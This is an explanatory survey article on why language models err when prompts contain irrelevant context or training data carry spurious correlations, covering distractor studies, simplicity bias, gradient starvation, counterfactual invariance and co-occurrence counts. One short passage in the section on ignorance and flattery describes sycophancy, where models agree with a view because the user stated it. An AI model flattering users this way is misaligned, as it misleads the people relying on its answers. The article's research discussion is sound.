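# Errors that language models make from irrelevant context and spurious correlations

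## What counts as an error from an irrelevant cue

Language models make some mistakes because their answer depends on something that has no bearing on the question. For example, the correct continuation of the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" is "Beijing", but the sentence about Japan, though true, can raise the score that a model gives to "Tokyo" as the next word. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) uses this prompt to introduce the problem.

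A second error involves grammatical patterns. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, gave OLMo-2, an openly released model, extra training on sentences in which each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. The model answered "France" to the nonsense prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", apparently because the prompt has the same order of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?" Nonsense prompts produced the trained answer in 13 to 24% of cases, depending on the size of the model.

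### From text to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the text that a user or another program supplies), it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If one token's logit rises by 1, its odds relative to any token whose logit is unchanged grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Intrusion Pathway* that, because the probabilities must sum to one, the right answer can become less likely either because its own logit falls or because another token's logit rises.

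The logits depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training. In *pretraining*, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a smaller, more selective collection, such as instructions paired with good replies. A model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can state from its weights alone, without relying on information in the prompt. That knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, so many products search for documents that seem to fit the question and add them to the prompt. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, and the documents it retrieves are sometimes off topic.

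Most current language models are transformers, in which components called *attention heads* copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. This is how a word near the start of a prompt can affect a prediction at the end. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 1,024 attention heads. Without the copying, the model could not connect "capital" with "China", but the copying also makes "Tokyo" available at the point where the answer goes. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced the term *contextual entrainment* for the rise in a token's logit when that token has appeared earlier in the prompt. They found this rise even for words picked at random.

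### A two-sided test

A model can err by changing its answer when only an irrelevant feature of the input changes, or by keeping the same answer when a relevant feature changes.

The right answer to "Where is Paris located?" is France, and it should still be France when the question is reworded as "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" The smallest model that Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned gave the right answer to 93% of prompts phrased as in its training, but to only 53% of paraphrases. "Where is Paris undefined?" has no sensible answer, so a model should no longer answer "France". On prompts altered like this, with a key word swapped for its opposite, models of all three sizes still gave the trained answer 90 to 93% of the time. The smallest model therefore often failed to keep its answer when only the wording changed, and usually gave the same answer even when the meaning changed.

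A *counterfactual edit* changes one feature of an input and keeps everything else fixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language programs that includes two kinds of test based on such edits. In an invariance test, the edit should leave the output unchanged. For example, a new place name in a review should not change the verdict on whether the review is favourable. In a directional expectation test, the output should change in a predictable way. Both tests compare a program's outputs with one another, so neither requires a set of correct answers. They should be used together, because a program that gives the same output for every input would pass every invariance test.

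An irrelevant cue can also make the right answer less probable without changing the answer the model gives. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures this effect on physics questions with a certified answer. For each family of questions, it reports the largest drop in the log-probability of that answer between the base version and any altered version. An ideal solver scores zero. The study counts a family as sensitive if the drop is at least 0.5, which means that the right answer has lost at least about two-fifths of its probability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was sensitive in 12 of the 35 families that involved an irrelevant variable.

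Average accuracy is a poor measure of these errors. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put unrelated statements before factual questions and found that Llama-3's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, while 38.3% of its answers changed. The discrepancy persists in newer models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long runs of made-up words before benchmark questions, and gpt-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. Its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions still dropped by as much as 12.2 points, but gains on other questions offset these losses in the average.

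Those gains still count as errors. If gibberish turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model's output depended on gibberish, and that dependence is the error. People usually discover it through a wrong answer.

### Cues from the prompt, cues from training

"Tokyo" came from the prompt. A *distractor* is anything in a prompt, from a stray sentence to a whole retrieved document, that does not help answer the question and may lead the model to a wrong answer. "France" came from training, where a grammatical pattern was correlated with one kind of answer. A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. The textbook example is an image classifier that may label a cow on sand as a camel because its training photos mostly showed cows in pastures and camels in deserts.

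The two sources are distinct in principle but often act together in a single answer. Cheng and colleagues gave a model the text "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was". Without the first sentence, the model correctly answered "French". With it, the model answered "Japanese", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying alone cannot explain the answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model combined the category the question calls for, a language, with the country it associates with Honda. The link between Honda and Japan is accurate parametric knowledge, but it is irrelevant to the film. Annotators examined 500 candidate answers that had appeared only after the addition of an unrelated sentence, and 71% were an identifiable feature of that sentence in the category the question called for.

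Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) collected looser associations of the same sort in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver", using a link between yellow and school buses that it learned in training.

One cue can also displace another. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked models to fill in a pronoun for a mechanic who had completed a repair. Nothing in the sentence settles the mechanic's gender, and the models' choices tracked cultural stereotypes about such roles, which they had learned in training. The researchers then added a sentence before it in which a pronoun referred to the customer. The correlation with stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. Testing either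 version alone would have pointed to only one of these cues, so a cue that seems absent may only have been overridden by a stronger one in that particular prompt.

### Why "irrelevant" is hard to define

The two-sided test presupposes that somebody can say which features are relevant. Researchers on retrieval usually count a passage as relevant if it contains the information needed to answer the question. Niu and colleagues show how little that settles. Their question is "Greece is located on the continent of", and they set four possible contexts beside it:

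- Messi is a football player.
- Japan is in Asia.
- Greece is in Asia.
- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

All four count as irrelevant because none contains the information needed to answer the question, but they have little else in common. The sentence about Messi is true and on another subject. The one about Japan is also true, but it shows what kind of answer is expected and mentions a wrong answer of that kind. "Greece is in Asia" contradicts what the model has learned, so it is a case of *knowledge conflict*. The last is grammatical but meaningless.

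Some text that isn't about the question helps the model answer it. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", which is a fair reading of an ambiguous phrase. When the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" came first, its top completion was "Spanish". Kukreja and colleagues measured the same effect for a question about Germany.

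| Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France multiplies the odds of "Berlin" by about six against any token whose logit does not move. It also closely resembles the sentence about Tokyo, which appears in the literature as an attack. The same sentence can favor "Berlin" and still work as an attack, because it may raise the logits of the right answer and a wrong one together, and the effect depends on which rises more. The remark that computers are useful looks harmless, but it cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third. This is one example, and the sizes will differ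 from question to question, but the column gives good reason not to treat "irrelevant context" as a single thing.

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives a more principled definition based on intervention, in which a circumstance is relevant to an outcome if changing the circumstance changes the outcome. By this definition, relevance often belongs to combinations of words. In "the English word 'dog' translates to the German", neither "dog" nor "German" alone is enough to determine "Hund", but together they are. An error can then be defined exactly as a case where changing a feature changes the model's answer but not the right answer, or the reverse.

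Someone still has to draw up the second list, and people draw it up differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out what each meant by "spurious". Only 12 used the word in its settled statistical sense, a correlation that is not causal. The most common complaint was that a correlation would not hold on new data (44%), followed by complaints that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it did social or ethical harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%); some papers made several of these complaints. A correlation can be non-causal and still hold on new data. The height of the tide goes with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both, and a forecaster could rely on that for centuries. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness reflects the intentions of a developer or user more than any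 property of the data. That seems too strong for a factual question with one right answer, since no user's intentions make Tokyo the capital of China, but they have a point about much else that people ask of these systems.

In medicine, swapping a patient's gender to see whether a model's advice changes may also change which advice is correct, because some conditions are more common in one sex. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, therefore keeps only the cases in which the majority verdict of clinicians was the same before and after the edit, so that any remaining instability comes from the model. On one set of recommendations, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient's message took on an uncertain tone. The method is expensive, and it lets a panel of experts define relevance, though they are probably the right people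 to do so. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) similarly observes that the same personal detail can be relevant to one request and lead to stereotyping in another. A user's age matters to a question about drug doses but hardly ever to one about spreadsheet formulas, so no list of forbidden features could capture the difference.

Another reason for caution is that users usually want the model to follow the prompt. A person who pastes in a contract wants answers from that contract, and a novelist who writes that Greece is in Asia may want the next chapter to respect that. Retrieval-augmented generation would be pointless if models always relied on their parametric knowledge over the retrieved documents. Gonen and colleagues accept that even the leakage they document is not necessarily good or bad, and that its effects depend on the user and the application. For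 example, adding a school bus to a story about a man who likes yellow may not make the story worse.

### Ignorance and flattery

A model that never learned the capital of a small country will get the question wrong with or without a distractor, so the question should first be asked on its own. Zheng and Shi include this check in their scoring. They define a margin as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the distracting one, and count a case only if the margin is positive on the bare question and falls by at least 0.5 when the distractor is added. About three-quarters of their test cases (1,722 of 2,280) qualified. In those cases the distractor weakened the model's preference for the right answer but did not necessarily reverse it.

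Distraction and ignorance are not entirely separate, though. Zhang and colleagues found that meaningless text was somewhat more likely to change a model's performance on questions where its answers already varied (a rank correlation of 0.21 in their more careful estimate). This variation did not predict whether the text would help or hurt. Weak knowledge seems to make an answer easier to change, but the cue still causes the change.

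Models sometimes agree with a view because the user has expressed it. This is called sycophancy, and it is separate from distraction, though the two can look alike, as when a user writes that the capital of Germany is Munich and the model agrees. Keeping the word but removing the opinion can tell them apart. Niu and colleagues placed the single word "Asia" before the question about Greece, and it distracted Llama-3.1-8B even though it made no claim for the model to agree with. Sycophancy is an even less likely explanation for their results with randomly drawn words. "Promotion" also gained in score when it was placed before a question about the colour of a mango.

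## Why learning to predict text rewards irrelevant cues: the theory

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower one number, its average prediction error. For a text of T tokens, the usual measure of that error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ_i log P(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})

The loss on a token is close to zero when the model predicted it with near certainty, and rises as the probability the model gave it falls. It doesn't depend on why the model made the prediction. If some property of the earlier text correlates with the next token in the training data, using that property to predict the token lowers the loss, whether or not the property is what makes the token correct.

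Most tokens can be predicted from several such properties. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists memorised phrases, syntactic templates, stylistic cues, correlations with the topic and shallow associations of meaning. Learning any one of these lowers a model's loss on the token, even if the model has learned none of the reasoning that would lead to the same word.

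### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally common. A causal cue in the text points to the right answer 80% of the time. A spurious cue points to it 95% of the time in the training data. The two cues are independent given the answer, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

Now suppose the causal cue points to A and the spurious cue to B. If A is right, this combination has probability 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If B is right, it has probability 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. The probability that B is right is therefore 0.19 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 0.83. To minimise its loss on the training data, a model must give the higher probability to the spurious cue's answer whenever the two cues conflict.

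Suppose the spurious cue later becomes random. The table gives the results for three ideal predictors, with the loss in bits. Always answering "fifty-fifty" would give a loss of 1 bit.

| Cues used | Training accuracy | Training loss | Later accuracy | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal only | 80% | 0.72 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Spurious only | 95% | 0.29 | 50% | 2.20 |
| Both | 95% | 0.23 | 50% | 1.67 |

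The predictor with the lowest training loss uses both cues, but the causal cue only changes its confidence, never its answer. When the spurious cue no longer predicts the right answer, accuracy falls to 50%, although the causal cue alone would still give 80%. The predictor's loss is then also higher than if it had given each answer a probability of 50%, because it is confident in many of its wrong answers.

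This case fits a definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the answer, beyond what the core feature gives, in training but not in deployment. The definition compares the training and deployment distributions, so nobody can tell from the training data alone whether a feature is spurious.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports a similarly structured experiment. The task was to distinguish handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80 or 90% of the training images, but in only 10% of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% on the test.

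More data of the same kind would not help in the 80/95 example, since it would only confirm the figure of 95%. But if the training set contained enough counterexamples to bring the spurious cue below 80%, the model would follow the causal cue whenever the two conflicted. This is a reason to expect some benefit from the variety of text that large models are trained on. However, nobody knows the equivalents of 80 and 95 for a given question to a language model, and a real prompt contains many partial cues that are not independent of one another. The example therefore shows which cue training favors, but the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment.

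### Why a network may settle on the easier feature

In that example the spurious cue was the better predictor, but a network can also rely on a worse predictor because it is easier to learn. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple functions. Researchers first discussed it mostly as a virtue because it seemed to explain why large networks do not merely memorise their training data.

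Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset to show how a preference for simple cues can lower accuracy. One input separated the two classes with a single cut, but gave no information in a tenth of the examples, so a classifier that used it alone could reach 95%. Each of the other inputs separated the classes perfectly, but only with six cuts between seven alternating bands. The trained networks reached about 95%. Scrambling the easy input reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others made no difference. When the easy input was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%, which shows that they were capable of using the harder inputs.

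The researchers could define "simple" exactly only because they had designed the data. They conjecture that the result extends to other data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on partly synthetic data because it lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

*Gradient starvation* is one explanation of how the easier feature crowds out the other. Training repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, opposite to the gradient. If a model gives the right token probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p). Its magnitude falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once an easy feature has raised the probability to 0.99, the example therefore provides too little training signal for the model to learn a harder feature that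 is also present.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* defined it more precisely, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when their learning is coupled, in a two-class task with two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. It also repeats a thought experiment about a network trained on a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. The network can bring the loss to zero by following the arrows, and after that nothing in the loss pushes it towards learning chess.

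LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, did not rely on a near-linear network. In their task, the right answer depends on whether two binary inputs match (the logical function XOR), so neither input alone predicts it. A third input agrees with the answer in nearly every example. They proved that a two-layer network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast, and that this hinders learning the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy on the examples where the third input disagrees with the answer tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the rule if the third input were absent. Some forms of group-robust training, which gives extra weight to such examples, are based on the assumption that networks learn the spurious feature first.

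The proof requires the share of misleading examples to shrink towards zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious feature. Natural text is probably closer to the fixed-share case, since exceptions to most shortcuts keep appearing throughout a large corpus.

How strongly a feature shows in the input also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simple linear model. Let β_c be the strength of a core feature that is always right, β_s the strength of a spurious feature, and α the probability that the spurious feature agrees with the answer. The spurious feature dominates early learning if

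β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

For a cue that is right 95% of the time, the factor in brackets is 0.9, so the cue needs to be only about 11% stronger than a feature that is never wrong.

Simplicity bias is not harmful in itself. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of digits and compared the standard training method with Muon, a newer one that learns features more evenly. The standard method did better when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright, because the spurious pixel was then the simplest feature.

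#### How the amount of data changes the outcome

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training data. A solution costs L bits to describe, plus D excess bits for each of N examples. If the reliable solution is more complex but predicts better, it becomes the cheaper one when

N > (L_reliable − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_reliable)

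For instance, a reliable rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per example gives a net saving only beyond 100,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured digits, and the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

They also found a case in which more data did harm. Each digit image carried a watermark drawn from a set of patterns specific to the image's source. The watermark predicted the label well but took many examples to learn. With a moderate amount of data the networks used the shape of the digit, and with more data they switched to the watermark. The 80/95 example belongs with this second case, because the reliable rule predicts less accurately there and more of the same data would not change that.

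Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes reliable solutions easier to learn, since the weights already contain much of the structure that those solutions need. If so, experiments on networks trained from scratch may overstate how readily a pretrained model learns a crude shortcut during fine-tuning. But by the same reasoning, pretraining should also make elaborate irrelevant cues easier to learn. A network that had never learned about car makers could not use the link from Honda to Japan to the Japanese language, which misled a model asked about a film.

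A few papers extend the argument to transformers. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) splits the gradient into components along different directions. The size of each component is the curvature of the loss in that direction times the remaining distance to the minimum. If the curvature is much greater for grammatical features than for features of meaning, grammar dominates each update and the model learns meaning slowly. This would be consistent with OLMo-2 answering "France" to a nonsense prompt that had the right grammatical pattern. The derivation assumes this difference in curvature, which the paper supports with its own measurements, and the formula holds only near a minimum of the loss. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses "gradient starvation" more loosely, to mean that easy, frequent tokens take up most of the training signal at the expense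 of rare, informative ones. This competition is between tokens, so it could occur even if no single token had two competing features.

Theory of this kind cannot yet predict which properties of a prompt are "simple" for a model with billions of weights, or whether a starved feature recovers over a full pretraining run. It also does not settle whether larger models should be more or less prone to these errors, so that too has to be measured.

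### Why copying is usually a good policy

Simplicity bias concerns features that a model learned in training. The influence of a word that merely appeared in the prompt probably comes from something else, the way words cluster in natural text instead of being spread uniformly. A surname that is very rare in English as a whole may occur thirty times in an article about its owner. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, 2022) calls this property *burstiness*. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) describes it in terms of groups of related entities, which come up often in some contexts and rarely in others.

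Burstiness makes earlier text very useful for predicting later text. Suppose a surname makes up one in a million words across a corpus, but one in a thousand of the words that follow its first appearance in a document. Once it has appeared, the best estimate of its probability at any later point is about a thousand times higher. If the other logits stay the same, its logit should rise by ln 1000, or about 6.9. A model that predicts such text well must therefore raise the logits of words it has already seen, and this increase is contextual entrainment.

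Chan found that transformers developed the ability to learn from material in the prompt when items in the training data appeared in clusters and many classes were rare. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not develop this ability from the same kind of data, so the architecture seems to matter as well as the data.

The policy can lead to errors when a program has assembled the prompt. In an ordinary article, a single writer with a subject in mind produced both the first mention of a name and the next one. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives, as a first condition for a spurious correlation, a factor that is informative in the training data about both the features and the answer. The writer's subject is such a factor. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine chose the passage only because it resembled the question. If a user asks who founded a company's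 Canadian branch, for example, the search might return a page that names the parent company's founder five times. In natural text, five mentions would make a sixth likely, but here that name is the wrong answer.

A change of subject might indicate that earlier words are no longer useful for predicting the next ones. Passages retrieved by a search engine tend to lack this cue, because the engine selects passages on the same subject as the question. A model couldn't solve this by never copying from the passages, because they often contain the answer.

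The account is plausible, but its last step is an inference. Chan studied whether models learn from context, not whether irrelevant words distract them. A general copying policy would produce the rise that Niu and colleagues found for random words, but other explanations could also fit. Burstiness alone also cannot predict which words in a prompt will most influence the output, or how much later fine-tuning on questions with supporting documents changes the policy.

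### The dispute over the word "spurious"

In most text, a word's earlier appearance is excellent evidence that it will appear again, though it doesn't make the word right. Whether this counts as a spurious cue depends on the definition, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that existing studies don't precisely define the difference between core features and shortcuts.

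Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position, arguing that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can be negated or sarcastic. They define a *competency problem* as one in which every answer is equally likely given any single feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR rule meets this condition exactly, because neither of its two inputs predicts the answer on its own.

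Real datasets violate this condition, which Gardner and colleagues model as selective rejection. In their model, a data collector who finds "amazing" in a negative review discards the example with probability r and draws another. The share of positive examples among those containing the word is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is 0 and two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes the bias easier to detect. The researchers intend the model to approximate the results of human bias and make no claim about its psychology.

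To check whether models learn such correlations, they also fine-tuned a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and then gave it single words. The model's probability for a class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly correlated with that class in training than for weakly correlated words. They acknowledge that a single word is an unnatural input, and the model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

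The definition suits a test of comprehension better than it suits next-word prediction, because word frequencies are part of what a language model is trained to reproduce. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation with "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate classifications. If their criterion were extended to factual questions, the link between "Paris" and "France" would be suspect.

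Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so "pizza" and "delicious" both appear more often in positive reviews. Gardner and colleagues' criterion does not distinguish between these correlations. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence leaves its sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. A feature can therefore help predict the answer without affecting it.

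A word can also affect the right answer without predicting it on its own. Suppose half of the favourable reviews say that the food "was delicious" and half that it "wasn't disappointing", while the unfavourable ones are split evenly between "wasn't delicious" and "was disappointing". Neither the verb nor the adjective alone then predicts the verdict, although changing either one reverses the meaning. Every word in the grammar can be uninformative only if the balance is this exact, and Eisenstein concludes that this will almost never happen in richer language. He recommends concentrating on features that are informative even though the right answer does not depend on them, and argues that identifying them requires knowledge of the subject.

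He also argues that such correlations tend to break because how often people say particular things varies between settings, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. For example, a different group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Some correlations of this kind do hold across settings, such as the link between tides and bright nights.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, had already supplied the causal definition on which Eisenstein drew. Let Z be a property that should not influence the prediction, such as the cuisine named in a review, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

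f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Ordinary data contain each text in only one version, so nobody can verify this equation from them directly. Veitch and colleagues derived weaker conditions that data can test, and the right condition depends on the direction of causation. When a film reviewer writes a text to express an opinion, the answer causes the text, and an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z among examples with the same answer. When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text causes the answer. If a common cause links Z to the votes, the predictor's output must be independent of Z altogether. In one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments, BERT, an older language model, became more sensitive to irrelevant edits when trained to meet the condition that did not match its data.

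Neither uninformativeness nor invariance is the right criterion for some features. Adding "not" can change the right answer, so a good model must respond to it, but a model that judges two sentences contradictory just because one contains "not" has learned a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features on which the answer partly depends are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. The model must combine such a feature correctly with the rest of the sentence, and a test that changes only one word may not show whether it does.

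Counterfactual invariance is the most useful of these definitions for distractors, because a tester can write both versions of a prompt instead of inferring the missing one from data. The tester must still name Z and know that changing it leaves the right answer the same. The definition is harder to apply to pretraining, because a web corpus mixes text that people wrote to express an answer with text that gave rise to one, so no single causal diagram describes it. Veitch and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their method to question answering. Even a complete definition would only classify errors that someone had thought to look for, and would not predict which of the many correlations in a corpus a given model has learned.

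## Correlations learned in training: corpus counts and planted examples

To find out which correlations models learn, some researchers count how often words appear together in a model's training text and check whether its wrong answers follow the counts. Others put a correlation into the training text themselves and check whether the model learns it.

### Wrong answers and word counts

Researchers can count co-occurrences in a model's training text only if the developer has published it. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", covering 41 kinds of relation. For each fact, they counted the documents in the Pile that mention both the subject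 and a possible answer. The models are now of historical interest, but later studies still use this kind of count.

The models recalled a fact less often when the answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents about the fact's subject. Larger models and fine-tuned models recalled more facts overall but showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did too, although Kang and Choi had to use the Pile in place of OpenAI's unpublished training data.

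They then wrote a trivial program that always picks the candidate that appears with the subject in the most documents. When the candidates were limited to answers that occur for the same relation, the program got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. Co-occurrence is therefore a simple cue that is right more often than not, so training should favour it. The equal scores don't prove that GPT-J uses this cue, since the program and the model could be right about different facts.

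The errors are more telling. In 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers, the word it chose shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. Kang and Choi give these examples:

| Question | Right answer (shared documents) | GPT-J's answer (shared documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where was *La Promesse* made? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
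| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Where is Were Ilu? | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) |

In a different kind of test, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The model needs only to understand the two sentences, and whether the conclusion is true is irrelevant. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the predicate of each first sentence with a random one, so that the conclusion should rarely follow (in a manual check, it still did in 9.6% of cases). Separately, they asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown.

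Models were about twice as likely to wrongly label a conclusion as following from a random sentence if they labeled the conclusion itself as true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B, all now old models. LLaMA and PaLM had not been fine-tuned, so this tendency must come from pretraining.

McKenna and colleagues also found that models rely on word frequency when judging whether one sentence implies another. Specific verbs tend to be rarer than general ones, and they usually imply the general ones. For example, anyone who sprints also runs. If the first sentence has a rare verb and the second a common one, that is therefore some evidence that the first implies the second, whatever the verbs mean. To keep the models from relying on remembered facts, the researchers replaced names with placeholders such as "location X". The models were then 1.6 to 2.0 times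 as likely to affirm a false implication when the first predicate was the rarer one.

The frequencies came from Google's counts of words in books, because the models' own training corpora were private or too large to search. The study therefore links errors to the statistics of English in general. The effect on accuracy was still large. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on questions where its belief about the conclusion favored the right answer, and 10.8 where it favored the wrong one.

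#### When one part of a question overrides another

Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the open model OLMo-7B named Fei-Fei Li, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this *knowledge overshadowing*: the model satisfies one condition in the question and ignores another. If A and B are the two conditions, the model's distribution over answers y satisfies

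P(y | A, B) ≈ P(y | A)

so B might as well be missing. OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, is public, which let the researchers count mentions of the male and female versions. They found 431 for male AI scientists and none for female ones. For nurses, where the model failed to keep to men, the female version led by 112,177 to 5,124.

These counts illustrate the idea more than they test it, because they cover only five prompts and don't measure how often OLMo makes such errors. In one of the five, the model answered "Albert Einstein" when asked who was *not* a physicist known for relativity. The affirmative version outnumbered the negated one by only 11,365 to 7,265, which seems unlikely to be the whole reason the model ignored "not". A 2025 follow-up by largely the same team uses the same five prompts for its evidence from a natural corpus.

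*Semantic leakage*, as in Gonen and colleagues' example of yellow and the school bus, probably has a similar origin. But GPT-4o's training data are private, so outsiders cannot check whether leaks are stronger between ideas that appear together more often in the data.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also approximates how often a fact appeared in OLMo's training data by counting the documents in Dolma that contain both the fact's subject and its object. When names are spelled alike in two languages, as "France" and "Paris" are in English and French, one count covers both languages, although the study found that this did not undermine its results. The count also includes documents that mention Paris and France without saying how they are related.

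In that study, a high count means the model had many chances to learn a fact. Kang and Choi use the same kind of count to measure how strongly the model might be biased toward a wrong answer. These two uses make evidence from counts hard to interpret.

### Why counts cannot separate a misleading association from a rare fact

Kang and Choi illustrate their hypothesis with made-up counts in which Canada appears with Toronto in 246 documents and with Ottawa in 19. If a model gives Toronto as the capital, it may have learned the fact about Ottawa, but the stronger association with Toronto overrode it. Or it may never have learned the fact from so few documents, and guessed a city it associates with Canada. In the second case, the association determines which wrong answer the model gives, but the model is wrong because it never learned the fact. Either way, errors will be concentrated among rare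 facts, and the wrong answers will be words that often appear with the subject.

Part of the pattern also follows from arithmetic. Kang and Choi grouped the facts by the share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer. Where the share was close to 100%, none of GPT-J's wrong answers had a higher count than the right one, and where it was about 1%, 95% of them did. If the right answer is in every document about the subject, no other word can have a higher count, and if it is in only one document in a hundred, almost any sensible wrong answer will have a higher count.

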